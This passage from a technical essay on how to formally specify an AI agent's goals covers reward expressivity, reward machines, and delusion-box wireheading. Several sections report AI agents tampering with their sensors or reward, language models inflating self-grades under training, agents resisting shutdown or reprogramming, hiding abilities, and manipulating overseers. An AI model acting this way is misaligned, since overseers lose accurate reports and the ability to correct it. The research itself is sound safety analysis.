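They also require a strategy that achieves the goal however the environment behaves. The office robot can't meet this standard, even with unlimited attempts at cleaning. Each attempt works with probability 0.8, so the robot is practically certain to succeed eventually, but it could still fail forever. A designer could instead score each strategy by the probability that its run satisfies the formula. The robot would then have a reason to clean, and it could compare strategies that don't guarantee success.

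### Adopting and dropping goals

Agents also need rules for changing their goals. In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 theory, an agent keeps a "persistent goal" until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. Later logics added priorities and commands. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, a 2010 logic by Khan and Lespérance handles incomplete knowledge but requires only that an agent's goals be consistent with each other and with what it knows. An agent could therefore keep a set of goals that it has no sure way to achieve.

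The 2026 framework rules this out. The agent keeps a list of goals in order of priority and a strategy that guarantees all of them. When somebody proposes a new goal at a given rank, the agent checks whether it can guarantee that goal along with every goal ranked above it. If it can't, it rejects the proposal. If it can, it adds the goal, then goes down the rest of the list and keeps each goal it can still guarantee along with those already kept. It will drop any number of lower goals to keep one higher goal. Suppose a robot plans to return some keys, mop the hall and mop the kitchen, in that order, and its owner inserts "keep the hall dry all day" in second place. The robot drops the goal of mopping the hall but keeps the goal of mopping the kitchen, even though the kitchen ranked lower.

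An agent partway through a goal needs to know what remains of it. One method rewrites the formula after every step. Once a robot has reached the coffee machine, "coffee, then office" becomes "office". The stored goal no longer mentions coffee, although the robot is still carrying out its original task. The rewritten formulas can grow exponentially, so the researchers also tried turning each goal into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of internal states that moves from one to another as events occur. The agent then needs to update only the current state.

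They tested both methods on a simulated vehicle that had to visit locations in sequence and change tyres that might go flat. They proposed 30 goals in each of six settings. When every new goal took top priority, the automaton method adopted 105 of the 180 goals and the rewriting method 77 before running out of time or memory. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the environment's description and doubly exponentially with the size of the goals. The framework assumes that the agent can observe the state fully and that another part of the system chooses the goals and their priorities.

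### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning replaces the formula with numbers. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed in 2004 that this loses nothing. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes his hypothesis that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...". A scalar is a single number.

In the standard version, the reward is *Markov*, which means that it depends only on the latest step. It is a function $R:S\times A\times S\to\mathbb{R}$ of a state, the action taken there and the state that follows. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent chooses its policy to maximise the expected value of

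$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Suppose the office robot receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with a clean floor, and $\gamma=0.9$. If the floor is clean from the first step on, the discounted total is $1/(1-0.9)=10$. If it becomes clean two steps later, the total is $0.9^2\times10=8.1$. The goal is therefore the pair $(R,\gamma)$, since changing the discount factor can change which behaviour is best even when the rewards stay the same.

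Different rewards can also express the same goal. Suppose the owner gives the robot an extra point for every crumb it puts in the bin, with no penalty for spilling crumbs. The robot may do best by spilling crumbs and binning them again forever. Abel and Ho recall a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that gives a way to avoid such loops. The designer picks a function $\Phi$ that scores how promising each state is, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The robot then loses as many points for spilling a crumb as it gains for binning it, up to discounting, and the best policies are the same as under the original reward.

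The hypothesis doesn't specify who computes the reward. The robot might compute it from its own observations, which gives the robot a reason to tamper with them, or a designer who sees more than the robot does might compute the reward and send it. The hypothesis is also a claim about how to describe goals, so it doesn't imply that a system trained on a reward will pursue that reward.

### What a Markov reward cannot express

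A Markov reward cannot depend on past events that the current state does not record. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) illustrates this with the coffee task on a grid, where the state is the robot's position. Arriving at the office should earn a reward of 1 if the robot has already been to the coffee machine and 0 otherwise, but the robot's position is the same in both cases.

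Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks have this problem. They separate the task that a designer has in mind from the reward that communicates it to the agent, and consider three things a task might be:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must give every acceptable policy the same, highest value, or, in a looser version, give every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.
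- A partial ordering of policies, which the values must match.
- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which their total rewards must match.

They consider only deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state, and take a policy's value at the starting state. For each of the three kinds of task, they prove that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. (Abel and Ho's informal restatement, on which every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies, is too strong. If there is only one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others always works.)

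One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward gives exactly these four the highest value. A smaller case shows why. A robot mops two tiles, one after the other, each either lengthways or crossways. Both strokes should go the same way to avoid visible streaks, but either way will do. Let $\ell_1$ and $c_1$ be the rewards for mopping the first tile lengthways and crossways, and $\ell_2$ and $c_2$ the rewards for the second. Ignoring discounting, the four policies have these values.

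| First tile | Second tile | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthways | Lengthways | Yes | $\ell_1+\ell_2$ |
| Crossways | Crossways | Yes | $c_1+c_2$ |
| Lengthways | Crossways | No | $\ell_1+c_2$ |
| Crossways | Lengthways | No | $c_1+\ell_2$ |

The two acceptable values add up to $\ell_1+\ell_2+c_1+c_2$, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of the four rewards can make both acceptable values higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies the second tile's rewards by a constant. This is because the best stroke for the second tile depends on the first stroke, which a Markov reward for the second stroke can't take into account. Abel and colleagues prove the impossibility for a two-state task in which the robot must take *different* actions in the two states. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns their task into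 this one.

They also give an algorithm that takes a set of acceptable policies and either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

1. List the acceptable policies, and every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable one in exactly one state. These near misses form the "fringe".
2. For each listed policy, compute how often it is expected to take each action in each state, counting later visits for less. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards, so it is a linear function of the unknown rewards.
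3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal values, and require these to exceed every fringe policy's value by at least $\varepsilon$.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If the result is positive, return the rewards. Otherwise report that no suitable reward exists.

In the mopping task, the fringe consists of the two mixed policies. Step 3 requires $\ell_1+\ell_2=c_1+c_2$, $\ell_1\ge c_1+\varepsilon$ and $\ell_2\ge c_2+\varepsilon$. Adding the two inequalities gives $\ell_1+\ell_2\ge c_1+c_2+2\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ cannot be positive, and the algorithm reports failure. The algorithm needs to check only the fringe because a policy that isn't optimal can always be improved one state at a time until it is. An optimal policy must be acceptable, so these improvements take any unacceptable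 policy through the fringe. If the acceptable policies beat those in the fringe, they therefore beat all other unacceptable policies too. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, provided that rewards can take any of infinitely many values.

A reward can sometimes express the looser version of the first kind of task when it cannot express the strict one. Suppose every way of mopping is acceptable except crossways on both tiles. If the three acceptable policies must have equal values, the unacceptable one has that value too, since the sums in the table must match. If their values may differ, a reward of 1 for each lengthways stroke and 0 for each crossways one gives the acceptable policies values of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0.

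Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by running the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward expresses it in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even if the task is expressible in every possible one.

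### Giving the reward a memory

The mopping task becomes easy if the second tile's state records the direction of the first stroke. The designer can then reward a second stroke that matches it. A *reward machine* does this systematically. It is a finite automaton that tracks the run, and its current state determines which reward function applies. For the coffee task it needs three states, "no coffee yet", "coffee" and "done". It moves from the first to the second at the coffee machine, and from the second to the third at the office, where it gives a reward of 1. *DeepDFA* (2026) explains that the reward becomes Markov again when each environment state is paired with a machine state, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives an example where an agent receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for successive subtasks, but only if it completes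 them in the right order.

The automata that De Giacomo and colleagues build from temporal formulas have the same structure, except that they accept or reject a run instead of assigning it rewards. Designers can therefore state a task as a formula and train an agent on it with rewards.

An ordinary reward machine assigns a fixed number to each transition, so it can't represent rewards that vary at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalises it to cover them. Other goals, such as keeping a running total within a certain range, need a different kind of memory. Abel and Ho mention 2025 work on such goals by Ávila Pires and colleagues.

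Whether a Markov reward can express a task thus depends on what counts as the state. Similarly, whether Emily's refusal to sell her concert ticket looked consistent depended on what counted as an outcome. Abel and colleagues hold the state fixed because they are asking what a designer can tell an agent in a given environment. A designer who can redefine the state can express more tasks, though a state that includes a complete record of the past would quickly become too large to learn from.

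### The axioms behind the hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences and ask what conditions they must satisfy for the reward hypothesis to hold. In their account, a goal is a preference relation on probability distributions over finite histories, independent of any particular environment. One policy is better than another in an environment if, from some time on, the agent always prefers the distribution over histories that the first policy produces.

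Four of their axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. These four are enough to give each history $h$ a utility $u(h)$. They also give a kind of reward for each step, the increase in utility it brings, $u(h\text{ followed by the step})-u(h)$. But this reward can depend on everything that happened before the step.

To get a Markov reward, they add *temporal $\gamma$-indifference*. Write $e\cdot A$ for the single step $e$ followed by whatever $A$ brings. For each $e$ there must be a number $\gamma(e)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$, the agent is indifferent between

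$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(e)}(e\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(e)}{1+\gamma(e)}B\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(e)}(e\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(e)}{1+\gamma(e)}A.$$

In terms of utilities, this means that

$$u(e\cdot A)-u(e\cdot B)=\gamma(e)\,\bigl(u(A)-u(B)\bigr).$$

Putting $e$ before two futures may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward $r$ with $u(e\cdot h)=r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u(h)$. Here $u$ is a utility function whose expected value represents the preferences, and the empty history has utility 0. The reward is unique up to a positive factor. The preferences also determine the discount factor, so the designer can't choose it for convenience, and it may vary from step to step. The revised paper comes with a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

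The mopping task violates the fifth axiom. Let $A$ be a lengthways stroke on the second tile and $B$ a crossways one. The robot prefers $A$ after a lengthways first stroke, so the equation requires $u(A)>u(B)$, but it prefers $B$ after a crossways first stroke, which requires $u(A)<u(B)$.

Someone who doubts that Markov rewards can express every goal should therefore reject temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Wanting two strokes to match is not irrational, and the axiom seems to be more a bookkeeping convenience than a requirement of reason. But rejecting it achieves little, because adding a small memory makes such a goal expressible as a Markov reward again. Anyone who thinks a single number is the wrong kind of object to represent a goal has to reject one of the other four axioms. Philosophers already dispute completeness, and there are engineering reasons to give up continuity or independence.

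Continuity fails if some outcome is so bad that no benefit justifies any risk of it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Hausner, which shows that without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers. The agent compares the first numbers and looks at the next ones only to break ties. With a single unsafe outcome, two numbers are enough. The unsafe outcome gets $(-1,0)$ and a safe one gets $(0,u)$. Suppose the unsafe outcome is a fire, a mopped hall has $u=1$ and a dirty hall has $u=0$. If mopping has a 0.001 chance of starting a fire, its expected utility is $(-0.001,\,0.999)$. Safely leaving the hall dirty has utility $(0,0)$, so the robot doesn't mop.

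Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to rewards that arrive step by step. They show that, with suitable discounting, a single deterministic policy is still best from every starting state, as with ordinary rewards. They concede that the approach suits only goals that can't be traded off. This is a serious restriction because most actions slightly change the probability of a disaster, so a robot that uses its second number only to break exact ties might almost never use it.

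Independence fails for goals with a budget. Suppose the robot should clean as many rooms as possible but use at most 12 units of energy on average. Plan A cleans one room and uses 10 units, plan B cleans three and uses 14, and waiting cleans none and uses 4. The robot prefers A to B because B is over budget. Suppose instead that a coin flip decides whether it carries out its plan or waits. With A it then cleans half a room and uses 7 units on average, and with B it cleans one and a half and uses 9. Both are within budget, so it prefers B. Under independence, the coin flip would not change its preference. The best policy is to carry out B with probability 0.8 and otherwise wait, which cleans 2.4 rooms on average, whereas an agent that maximises an ordinary Markov reward never needs to randomise.

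Risk aversion is harder to classify. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If its goal is the average total minus a large penalty for variance, it does best to choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1. This requires memory, and Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom. But such a goal also violates independence. Suppose the penalty is four times the variance. A sure 1 scores 1 and a sure 0 scores 0, but an even chance of each scores $0.5-4\times0.25=-0.5$. The agent therefore prefers 1 to 0, but prefers a sure 0 to a coin flip between 0 and 1. With memory, a designer can choose a reward that makes the best policy in the example optimal, but no reward reproduces this agent's whole ranking of gambles.

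Some researchers use several rewards at once without ranking them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that multidimensional rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For mopping, a designer could give 1 for a lengthways stroke on the first tile and −1 for a lengthways stroke on the second, and accept only policies whose total is zero. Of the four policies, only the two that use the same stroke on both tiles pass. Requiring a total of zero imposes two constraints, that the total be at least zero and at most zero, so this goal too goes beyond maximising a single number.

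### Comparing seventeen formalisms

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal. Each turns a goal into a ranking of the policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. This table describes Markov reward and five of the alternatives.

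| Formalism | Score of a policy |
|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Expected discounted total reward |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted total, with rewards that depend on the machine's state |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the run satisfies a formula |
| Regularised reward | Expected discounted total, minus a penalty that depends on how the policy randomises |
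| Outer nonlinear reward | Some function of the expected discounted total |

Subramani and colleagues prove that each of the five alternatives to Markov reward can express a task that the other four cannot, so none of them can express everything that another can.

Demski's button illustrates one of these gaps. Suppose an agent pushes the button with probability $p$ each day until it has done so, and its goal is to push it eventually, no matter when. The formula $\Diamond\text{pushed}$ gives a score of 1 to every policy with $p>0$ and 0 to the policy with $p=0$. A discounted total can't produce this ranking, with or without a reward machine, because it varies continuously with $p$. If it is the same for all positive $p$, it must also be the same for $p=0$. A weakness of temporal logic is that a formula can only divide runs into two classes. If a robot can reliably bring about a mopped, a swept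 or a dirty floor, no formula ranks the three in that order, but a reward easily can.

Regularised rewards can favour unpredictable behaviour, for example in a security robot. An ordinary Markov reward can't make randomising strictly best, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well. Outer nonlinear rewards can express a target, such as keeping the expected total reward as close to 5 as possible.

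By Subramani and colleagues' definition, Markov reward and average reward can each express goals that the other cannot. This contradicts a 2026 table of goal languages in which Abel and Ho list average reward as more expressive. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions that both lead to the same state, where it stays forever. A Markov reward can favour one action, but the long-run average is the same for both because a reward received only once does not affect it.

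A formalism that can express any goal is easy to define. One of the 17 allows any ranking of policies, and another allows any assignment of scores to policies. But Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise such goals in general, since knowing one policy's score may not help predict the score of a similar policy. Markov rewards are much easier to optimise because an algorithm can compute a state's value from the next reward and the value of the state that follows, without comparing whole policies. The team concludes that no formalism both expresses everything the others can and is straightforward to optimise with current methods.

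Subramani and colleagues use a strict definition, which requires a formalism to reproduce a whole ranking of policies. A designer who cares only about the best policy could often use a formalism that does not meet this requirement. They reply that training often fails to find the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

The choice of formalism also affects attempts to learn goals from people. Many reward-learning methods fit a model that assigns a number to each step separately. If people judge the mopping robot by whether its strokes match, such a model can't represent their standard unless the state records the earlier stroke, no matter how many judgements they provide.

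## Goals about observations, world states or actions, since 2011

A robot that computes its reward from its own camera has a reason to tamper with the camera. In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked which kinds of goal give an agent such a reason.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the world into two parts, an inner environment and a *delusion box*. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the box applies a program $d_t$ to it, so the agent receives $o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$. The agent writes this program as part of its action. At first the box leaves observations unchanged, and the agent has to discover by experiment that the box exists.

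They considered four agents that learn in the same way but score different things. Three of them use the box. The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward as part of each observation, so it makes the box report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It starts using the box before it is certain that the box exists, at the latest when it assigns this a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. For $\bar r=0.8$, this threshold is about 0.83. The *goal-seeking agent* scores 1 when its observations meet some condition and prefers to meet it sooner, so it makes the box output the shortest sequence of observations that does. The *prediction-seeking agent* scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, and a box with a predictable output makes this easy. These last two agents stop observing their real environment, while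 the reinforcement-learning agent can falsify its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact.

Only the *knowledge-seeking agent* avoids using the box constantly. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it learns nothing about that environment from signals it writes itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI, but a designer who wants the floor mopped would have to give the agent a different goal.

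Ring and Orseau mostly offer arguments rather than full proofs. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple general result for rewards that depend only on observations. (*Wireheading* means manipulating one's own reward signal.) Suppose one action is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while actions that do the task earn at most $r<1$ on average. Then the first action is better by at least $1-r$, whatever the discount factor.

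They also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and grade their own work. When Llama's reward for summarising news articles was its own grade, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When the reward was an external grade, accuracy was about 0.2. Self-grades for summaries were too high by about 0.92 when they determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. This shows that training reinforces manipulation when the reward allows it. It is weak evidence about what the models were pursuing, because a reward equal to the self-grade gave them no incentive to write better summaries.

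### Scoring the world model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) blamed the delusion box problem on defining goals in terms of observations, and proposed using the agent's world model instead. Hibbard gives the example of two dogs that are out of sight. Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from this that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film on television would change what Hibbard sees without changing that judgement.

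An agent of this kind works in three steps:

1. It uses its history of actions and observations to infer the most probable world model $q$, with a preference for simple models.
2. It matches a specification from its designer, such as "John Smith is healthy", to a variable in $q$.
3. It scores each history $h$ by averaging over the hidden states $z$ that the model considers possible:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

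For the cleaning robot, $z$ is the condition of the floor. Suppose one goal gives 1 for a clean floor and another gives 1 for a camera report of "no dirt". The moves then have these expected scores.

| Move | Goal about the floor | Goal about the camera report |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

A robot with the first goal cleans, and a robot with the second covers its camera. If the camera couldn't be covered, both robots would clean, and nobody watching them could tell the two goals apart.

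Hibbard points out that the utility function has to depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. After covering its camera, the robot knows that the floor is dirty only because it remembers covering the camera. With the probabilities given earlier for the robot's own choices, the floor is clean with probability 0.57 when the report is "no dirt". If the utility function could use only the report, covering the camera would score 0.57, and cleaning would score $0.8\times0.57$, or about 0.46. The robot would cover the camera, although its designer had tried to give it a goal about the floor.

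So Hibbard's utility function is still a function from histories to numbers, and the world model is a way of computing it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explicitly states that a reward based on the whole history can capture any task that a reward based on beliefs can, because an agent's beliefs contain no more information than its history does. For example, a designer could reward the robot only while it follows one correct procedure. But anyone who could write that reward could usually program the procedure directly. With a goal about the floor, the designer specifies the result and the robot works out how to achieve it.

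Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples. In one, a variable takes a new random value every fourth step, and the agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value. An agent that keeps watching the variable is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, so its average score is 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to choose what it sees, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. An agent that scored 1 whenever its guess matched its next *observation* could use the box to make them match every time.

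The agent in Hibbard's example avoids the delusion box because accurate beliefs help it score well, which gives it a reason to keep observing the world. Hibbard acknowledges that this reason disappears in a deterministic world that the agent has already learned. Hibbard also gives no proof that covers a broad class of agents, and the method fails if the designer's specification matches nothing in the learned model, or matches several things. The method also depends on an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer, but argues that an agent with such a poor model would have simpler problems than wireheading.

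*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* adds a condition that is easier to overlook. If an agent learns its world model by predicting future observations, it has a reason to represent the floor only if the floor's condition sometimes affects what it will see. A designer can't attach a goal to a variable that the model never needed. (What happens to the goal when the agent replaces its model is a separate problem.)

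### Cartesian world models

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger (2021), classifies goals by their domain. A *Cartesian* world model has a sharp boundary between agent and environment, and is named after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Environment states $E$ lie outside the boundary and the agent's internal states $I$ lie inside it. Observations $O$ cross it inwards and actions $A$ cross it outwards. Four functions connect them. *Execute* and *observe* are the transition and observation rules of an ordinary world model. The other two belong to the agent. *Orient* updates its internal state using each observation, and *decide*, of type $I\to A$, chooses the next action. All except *decide* can involve chance.

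A goal can assign numbers to any of the four kinds of thing, or to combinations of them. It can also be about the *decide* function itself. A *conditional* goal takes a state or an observation and returns a utility function.

| What the goal is about | Example | What follows for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Environment states | A paperclip maximiser, which counts the paperclips in the world | It gains nothing by fooling its sensors, but would take over the world if it could do so fast enough |
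| Observations | A bot that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality | It manipulates its inputs, but typically leaves its internal states alone |
| Internal states | A bot that wants only inner peace | It alters its own internal states, or its inputs |
| Actions | "Twitch-bot", which has no sensors or memory and wants to twitch now | It has no interest in what its twitching causes |
| The *decide* function | An agent that adopts the decision function its overseer would most approve of | It has no direct reason to tamper with the overseer's approval |
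| Conditional | A bot that imitates the first thing it sees, like a duckling | It has no reason to influence what it sees first, if it treats that as settled |

The cleaning robot's goal could be any of the first four types. Suppose the robot can also make a move that overwrites its memory with the belief that the floor is clean. A robot whose goal is to be confident that the floor is clean would make this move and score 1. A robot whose goal is to perform the actions of cleaning would clean instead, even if it knew that its mop didn't work.

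The fifth type is less familiar. An agent that chooses each action to win approval might persuade its overseer that it is conscious and deserves a high score. In Xu and Hubinger's alternative, the agent compares whole decision functions and adopts the one with the most approval. An overseer would presumably disapprove of a function that openly manipulates overseers, but the agent could still adopt one that only looks safe.

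Goals about decision functions have another weakness. Suppose an agent wants a decision function that answers typical questions well. The questions people typically ask depend partly on how good they think its answers are, so the agent has a reason to hide its abilities and attract easier questions. Conditional goals are meant to remove this incentive by having the agent take the question as given before it considers what to do.

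### Types that look alike

Xu and Hubinger admit that some of these types are hard to tell apart. The construction that fits a utility function to any deterministic policy also converts a goal about the decision function into a goal about internal states and actions. An agent with the converted goal that cares only about the present step behaves the same as an agent with the original goal.

A conditional goal, of type $I\to(A\to\mathbb{R})$, takes an internal state and returns a score for each action. An ordinary goal, of type $I\times A\to\mathbb{R}$, scores pairs of internal states and actions. Both can be written as the same table of numbers, with a row for each internal state and a column for each action, yet only the conditional goal is supposed to be safe. Xu and Hubinger say they remain confused about this, but tentatively propose that a conditional agent must be certain of whatever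 it conditions on.

The difference seems to be in how the agent uses the table. A conditional agent compares numbers only within its current row, so adding 100 to every number in that row doesn't change its choice. An ordinary agent that plans ahead would try to get into that row. If this is right, the goal's type signature alone can't guarantee the safety property, because the property depends on both the goal and the rule for using it.

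The agent's time horizon also matters. A *corrigible* agent accepts shutdown and correction of its goal, but an agent that maximises its total approval over the years will resist shutdown, since it would lose the approval it could have earned later. Xu and Hubinger suspect that safe agents must be *myopic*, caring only about the present step or episode, but say that nobody understands myopia well enough to know whether it would be sufficient for safety.

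### The boundary between agent and environment

Xu and Hubinger concede that their classification depends on a boundary between agent and environment that doesn't physically exist. They expect an agent that discovers this to remain capable, as people did when they learned they were made of atoms. But its goal might become a different kind of goal. If the agent comes to think of itself as the entire universe, a goal about its decision function becomes a goal about world states and loses the safety properties that made it attractive.

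Even when a boundary is useful, we may be able to draw it in several reasonable places. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this is true of nearly all agents. If we draw the cleaning robot's boundary around its computer, the camera's report is an observation. If we draw it around the whole machine, the report is an internal state and the observation is the light that reaches the lens. A goal of getting "no dirt" reports then moves from the second row of the table to the third, although the robot hasn't changed. A goal about the floor stays in the first row either way.

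Some theorists think boundaries are more than a convention. Andrew Critch, cited in a comment on *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, defines a boundary as something that approximately separates the causes inside a system from those outside, as a cell membrane does. Others have looked for a formalism without a single dividing line, such as Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, summarised in the Alignment Newsletter.

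Engineers build a boundary into language-model agents, but it may not be the Cartesian boundary between agent and environment. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a learned core that exchanges symbols with an engineered runtime, the surrounding software. The runtime also holds some of the agent's control state and policies, so it is unclear whether it belongs to the agent or to the environment.

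Ring and Orseau had already weakened the boundary between agent and environment in the second half of their paper, where the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. They argue that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then behaves like an agent that wants only to survive. It can give itself the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact, so it protects its code. Their argument covers only the case where the sole possible replacement is a program that always does the same thing and makes the box output 0. Still, it suggests that a robot with a covered camera might not be harmless, since it would have a reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it. Even in this model, a computer outside the environment runs the agent's code.

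Removing the boundary altogether is much harder, because the function *execute* takes an action as input, and that action has to come from something separate from the environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the difficulty in terms of types, saying that an agent that is part of its world has to optimise an environment that is "not of type 'function'".

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tested the most direct repair on AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and favours simple ones. Their variant predicts its own actions and its observations as a single sequence, as if the same laws produced both. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, it never reliably learns to predict a very simple environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. Nobody knows whether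 the agent would ever choose those actions itself. If its predictions are rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, the variant learns every computable deterministic environment.

This repair changes the agent's beliefs but not its goal, since the reward still arrives as part of an observation. Wyeth and Hutter also discuss a more radical model by Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits inside the environment's computation. They doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. In such a model, observations, actions and internal states are parts of the world's state, so a goal about any of them is a goal about world states.

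## What happens to a goal when the world model changes, since 2011

A goal about world states depends on which states the agent's model contains. The objects and variables a model uses are its *ontology*. If an agent replaces its model with a better one that has a different ontology, its utility function may not assign a value to anything in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. In the paper's example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may not mention atoms at all, and has to work out which quantum states count as having that temperature.

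An agent with a goal about its observations never has this problem, because its sensors stay the same whatever it believes. But de Blanc, like Hibbard, rejects such goals because the agent may manipulate its own signals. Demski's proposal to attach utilities to propositions doesn't remove the problem, since propositions are also stated in the vocabulary of some ontology.

### Translating a utility function

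De Blanc's solution is to translate the old utility function. Let $O_0$ be the set of states in the old model, $O_1$ the set of states in the new one, and $U:O_0\to\mathbb{R}$ the utility function. The agent needs a map $\phi$ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. A new state $s$ then inherits the average utility of the old states it maps to:

$$U'(s)=\sum_{r\in O_0}\phi(r\mid s)\,U(r).$$

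Suppose the cleaning robot's old model has only two states, a clean floor with utility 1 and a dirty floor with utility 0. Its new model adds a third state, a damp floor. If $\phi$ maps "damp" to "clean" with probability 0.75 and to "dirty" with probability 0.25, the utility of a damp floor is $0.75\times1+0.25\times0=0.75$.

De Blanc chooses $\phi$ using only the structure of the two models, meaning how their states change under each action and what the agent would observe in them. A second map, $\psi$, goes from old states to new ones. The agent can then predict the result of an action either directly in the new model or by translating the current state into the old model, predicting there, and translating the result back. Good maps make the two predictions agree, and they also work in reverse, when the agent uses the new model to predict what happens in the old one.

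Let $T^x$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $x$, and $A$ the matrix of observation probabilities. Let $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly $Q$ approximates $P$, summed over the columns of the matrices. De Blanc chooses the maps that minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi).$$

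(The paper's displayed formula has an extra factor in each observation term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows its text.)

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search for a map from the new squares to the old ones, starting from ten random points. The best map it found matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, which matches the agent's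 original goal.

This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end. Suppose it had wanted to stand on the second of the four squares. That square is one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, these descriptions pick out different squares, the second and the third. The old model doesn't determine which description the agent cared about. De Blanc's map gives the second square a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5.

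The map is also less faithful than de Blanc suggests. He says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original, but the middle square of the five comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276.

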